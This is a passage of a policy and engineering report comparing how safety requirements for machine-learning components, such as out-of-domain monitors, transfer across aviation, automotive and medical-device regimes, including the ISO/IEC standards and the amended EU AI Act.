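Many device makers will also build on another company's general-purpose model without being able to inspect its training data. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA's paper includes questions on device master files for these models. A master file lets a supplier give confidential information directly to the FDA, which device makers can refer to without seeing. This could give reviewers evidence that the device maker can't supply. The device maker would still need to know when the supplier changes the model, so it can repeat its own tests.

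## Using one set of requirements under three approval regimes

A supplier might sell the same image-recognition model to an aircraft maker, a carmaker and a maker of diagnostic software, and would like to write its safety requirements once. Williams describes the nine-area framework as applicable to all three fields. One way to test that is to follow a single requirement into each product:

> When conditions leave the operational design domain, the monitor shall detect this in at least [share] of cases within [time], with no more than [number] false alarms per hour. After an alarm, the system shall [safe response].

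This wording fits any type of model and makes sense in a cockpit, a car or a clinic, but nobody can check it until someone specifies the missing details.

### Filling in the blanks

**An aircraft.** A learned runway detector must not guide the aircraft in thick fog. Suppose that doing so would be a major failure condition, which the FAA allows once in 100,000 flight hours. Suppose also that the aircraft meets such fog once in 1,000 flight hours, and that every undetected case counts as a failure. The monitor may then miss 1 case in 100, which takes about 300 test cases without a miss to demonstrate. (Apart from the FAA's limit, the numbers in these three examples are invented.)

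The National Academies give the example of a car whose automated system drives only on freeways, by day and in good weather. Its monitor could use satellite positioning to identify the road and a camera to check for darkness, fog and rain. Suppose the car leaves these conditions once in 10 hours, 1 undetected exit in 100 causes a crash, and the manufacturer decides to allow one such crash in a million hours. The monitor can then miss at most 1 exit in 1,000, and the test requires about 3,000 exits. The car needs a better monitor than the aircraft because it leaves its domain much more often. If the monitor uses a learned model to interpret the camera images, that model will also make errors.

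A doctor uses software to check photographs of moles. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 photographs show something outside the software's domain, such as a lesion under a nail, and a monitor that flags such photographs catches 90% of them. The software then assesses the other five. If 1 in 50 of those shows cancer and the software misses half of the cancers, it overlooks about one of these cancers per 20,000 photographs checked. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many cancers doctors would miss without the software.

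| | Runway detector | Automated driving system | Mole-checking software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | The authority sets the tolerable failure rate, and the applicant derives the monitor's limit from it | The manufacturer, which under UN rules must match a competent and careful driver | The manufacturer, which weighs the risk against the medical benefit |
| What is a safe response? | Withdraw the guidance and let the pilots use conventional instruments | Slow down and stop, or hand over with enough warning | Give no result and leave the diagnosis to the doctor |
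| Who reviews the evidence? | The FAA or EASA | A type-approval authority, or in the United States often nobody before sale | The FDA or a notified body |
| What happens after a failure? | The authority can order operators to fix or ground the aircraft | The authority can order a recall or, under type approval, withdraw the approval | The manufacturer reports serious incidents and corrects or recalls the device |

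According to the National Academies, the FAA generally gets involved early in development, while NHTSA more often does so near the end. An aircraft maker can therefore agree with the FAA on the monitor's miss rate before collecting test data, but an American carmaker may learn that its figure was too lenient only when NHTSA investigates a crash. The National Academies want manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it goes into broad use.

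They also want companies to tell an independent body for their field about crashes and near misses caused by a system misreading its surroundings. This would help, but separate bodies might not notice that a car crash and a missed tumour involved the same supplier's model.

### What carries over

| Part of the evidence | Can another sector reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Records of the data behind the basic model | Yes, if the model is unchanged |
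| Formula for the number of tests | Yes, but the independent case is a flight, a drive or a patient |
| Method of detecting unusual inputs | Yes, but each product needs its own calibration and tests |
| Acceptable risk | No, because it depends on the harm, the exposure and the alternatives |
| Integrity level | No, because each sector grades different things |
| Human role | No, because a pilot, a passenger and a doctor can do different things |
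| Legal effect | No, because an approval covers only the product that the authority assessed |

Records of the training data are useful to every customer, but the data alone don't fully determine how a model behaves. Ladkin (2022), in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, cites work by a Cambridge group around Ross Anderson showing that reordering training data can change how the resulting network behaves. A supplier that retrains its model on identical data therefore has to record the order and repeat the tests.

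Methods for detecting unfamiliar objects transfer between domains less well than they seem to. The National Academies explain that a network learns to represent only what its training task requires. If a new object differs from familiar ones in some other way, the network may not represent the difference, and a monitor that relies on the network's internal values will then miss it. Good results on runway images are therefore weak evidence that the same method will work on skin images.

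*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a runtime monitor, FAME, as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. FAME detects failures of the learned component and can trigger a safe state. The paper presents this approach as a path to certification for the most safety-critical applications, which is plausible for a shuttle that can stop, but much less so for an aircraft that must keep steering after touchdown.

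Most of the information used to write such a requirement also comes from the product. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) derives requirements for a component that detects whether an automated car is inside its permitted area. Following ISO/PAS 8800, it draws on the component's functions, the safety requirements allocated to it, its possible inputs, general AI safety properties, safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation. Only the general properties, such as robustness, could be applied to an aircraft more or less unchanged.

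Requirements that depend on the human's role are the hardest to transfer between regimes. The National Academies note that learned components in medical imaging commonly advise a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient. They consider this generally inconsistent with other safety-critical practice, where a system should be shown to comply without relying on human intervention. "Give no result" is an acceptable response in a clinic because a doctor can make the decision, but a driverless car has nobody to do so.

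### A common standard for functional safety and AI

Standards bodies call a standard horizontal if it applies across industries and vertical if it serves one. IEC 61508 is the main horizontal standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, considers how AI fits into this family. It covers three uses, which the campus shuttle can illustrate:

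- AI inside a safety function, such as the learned obstacle detector
- a conventional safety function that protects people from AI-controlled equipment, such as the laser scanner
- AI that helps engineers develop a safety function, such as a program that writes part of the scanner's code

TR 5469 classifies AI technologies by how far they could comply with existing safety standards, and classifies their uses by their effect on the system. It then compares the relative risk of each combination. Where developers can't show compliance with existing standards directly, TR 5469 divides the AI system's realisation into three stages and derives acceptance criteria for them. Because the route to acceptance depends partly on the technology, the approach is not fully algorithm-agnostic.

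It doesn't set a tolerable failure rate either. It defines tolerable risk as risk accepted "in a given context based on the current state of the art". Its list of abbreviations includes three established ways to judge whether a risk is tolerable. The first requires risk to be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable, the second requires a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces, and the third compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group. They can lead to different conclusions about the same product. The UN's comparison with a careful driver resembles the second, while medical risk management is closer to the first.

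TR 5469 also fits some medical products better than others. It describes a safety function as one that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. This description suits a ventilator, which has such a state, better than mole-checking software, which controls no equipment but can harm a patient by giving a wrong answer.

Technical reports are only informative, so ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, that sets requirements. BSI explains that existing horizontal safety standards don't cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. Unless otherwise stated, the new specification will apply to every type of AI. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, adds that developers should use Part 1, on requirements, with the applicable safety standards rather than as a replacement for them.

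The specification appears to be unfinished. DIN lists Part 1 as a project, and ISO/IEC's listing for Part 3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, shows a committee draft on which voting closed on 11 April 2026. Part 3 contains examples of application. A company can study the drafts but shouldn't base a compliance claim on them.

The National Academies expect TS 22440 to become a foundation for later standards. Their examples include programmable controls, road vehicles, machinery and industrial processes, but not aviation or medicine. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) criticises how TR 5469 conceives of learned subsystems within a system's architecture, and calls it an open question how to verify and validate them for safety-critical use.

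### The two routes of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a horizontal law, but it applies differently to the three sectors. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the publication date as 24 July, so the amendments took effect on 27 July.

The amended Act counts a component as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A monitor that checks a model's operational design domain could therefore qualify, as could the model itself.

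Aircraft and vehicles fall under Section B of the Act's Annex I, so only a few of the Act's articles apply to them directly. The main requirements for high-risk AI cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission must take these into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. An aircraft maker then complies with the aviation rules, and EASA remains the authority. The Act works in much the same way for vehicles, through type-approval laws. Until those laws contain such requirements, a carmaker has no direct duty to meet the Act's version of them for its driving system.

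**Medical devices.** Device law is in Section A, so AI in medical devices can be high-risk under the Act itself, as the law firm Taylor Wessing confirms. This generally applies only if the device needs assessment by a notified body, which excludes most Class I devices. Manufacturers of high-risk devices will have to meet both the device law and the Act. They follow the device law's usual assessment procedure, during which the notified body also checks the Act's requirements.

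| Date | What happens under the amended Act |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the Act with Section A laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where a Section A law already protects people equally well, so that parts of the Act need not apply |
| 27 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under Section A laws to apply for designation under the Act |
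| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk requirements start to apply to AI in products, directly for Section A |

In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, complains that industrial AI won an exemption while medical devices did not. The amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Machinery makers therefore gain a single rulebook but keep most of the duties. The association wanted the same for devices, and the Commission's decisions in 2027 could remove some of the duplication.

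Device types on the market before August 2028 can stay there without meeting the high-risk requirements unless their design changes significantly. Retraining the machine-learning model might count as such a change. If so, a manufacturer would have a reason to delay an update that helps the device find more tumours.

The Act's requirements mostly don't depend on the type of model, but the notified bodies that assess systems will need designation for particular technologies, with separate codes for symbolic AI, for machine learning that processes images or text, and for generative AI. A manufacturer that replaces an image classifier with a generative model could therefore need a different assessor even if the requirement stays the same.

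### An attempt at transfer from spaceflight

Bosch (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Spaceflight Safety-Critical Systems*, a master's thesis at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, tries to apply ideas from one sector to another. The thesis starts from SSP 50038, the safety requirements for computer-based control systems on the International Space Station. NASA's *Software Certification in Human-Rated Missions* includes SSP 50038 among the rules for certifying software on crewed missions. SSP 50038 was not written with AI in mind, and Bosch finds that it doesn't cover probabilistic behaviour, opacity or dependence on training data.

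The thesis proceeds in five steps:

1. Sort AI by how deterministic and transparent it is, how much it depends on data, and how predictably it fails.
2. Compare these characteristics with SSP 50038 to find gaps.
3. Write requirements that define a safe operating envelope for AI.
4. Apply them to cases from the station's life-support system.
5. Compare the result with SSP 50038, EASA's AI roadmap, ISO 21448 and UL 4600.

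Bosch concludes that the requirements fill gaps in the space rules and are consistent with the approaches used in aviation and cars. This is decent evidence that the subjects they cover apply across all three fields, but it doesn't show that EASA would accept a file prepared for NASA. The comparison includes no medical standard.

Life support also shows why the blanks must be filled in separately for each application. Suppose a learned component controls carbon dioxide removal from the cabin air, and its inputs leave the safe envelope. Shutting down the air system could kill the crew, so the safe response is to keep it running under conventional control.

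Bosch's framework also sets different conditions and restrictions for each category of AI. This makes it less neutral than the requirements Williams aims for, but perhaps more useful to an engineer choosing a model.

### Is a common framework worth having?

Suppliers would benefit most from a common set of requirements. The amended AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, with an exception for some open-source suppliers. This requirement applies directly to medical devices but not to cars or aircraft. Still, a supplier that has prepared this information for a device maker could give much of it to a carmaker, and a common format would keep the two from asking the same questions in different words.

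Many failures also have the same cause in every sector. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Similarly, a tumour detector could rely on marks from one hospital's scanner, and a runway detector could rely on the grass at one airport. A shared list of such failures would help teams that have not encountered them.

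Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, gives another reason in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. Kindermann expects that engineers who use AI in a safety function today would have to defend that choice after an accident, though one day they might have to defend not using it. Kindermann also wants AI developers who are pleased with a system's behaviour to answer questions about requirements, configuration management and proof, and those questions are the same in every industry.

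The first objection to a common framework is that its requirements may be too vague. Wording that has to suit both a cockpit and a clinic can easily turn into "The component shall respond appropriately to unusual inputs", which almost any product satisfies. Leaving blanks for the numbers and the safe response avoids this, provided that every blank must be filled in before the requirement is submitted.

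But teams can fill in the blanks without calculating the numbers for their own system. If the carmaker in the earlier example copied the aircraft's limit of 1 miss in 100, the form would look complete, but the expected crash rate would be one per 100,000 hours, ten times the carmaker's own limit. Each number therefore needs its hazard calculation beside it, and a reviewer who knows that sector has to check the calculation.

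The objection that a common framework loses context is harder to answer. An engineer can't learn from a general framework that cars leave their domain more often than aircraft, or that a doctor may trust a "harmless" result too readily. That knowledge is in each sector's standards and the people who use them, so a common framework can only refer to it. The National Academies similarly conclude that safety-critical machine learning needs new cross-cutting and domain-specific standards, and that harmonising the two is essential.

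They also warn that standards and regulations are slow to appear, especially when countries have to agree. The working group for TS 22440 formed in late 2023 and was still voting on drafts in 2026, while the car industry got ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024. But sector committees aren't always faster, as the delays to aviation's standard show.
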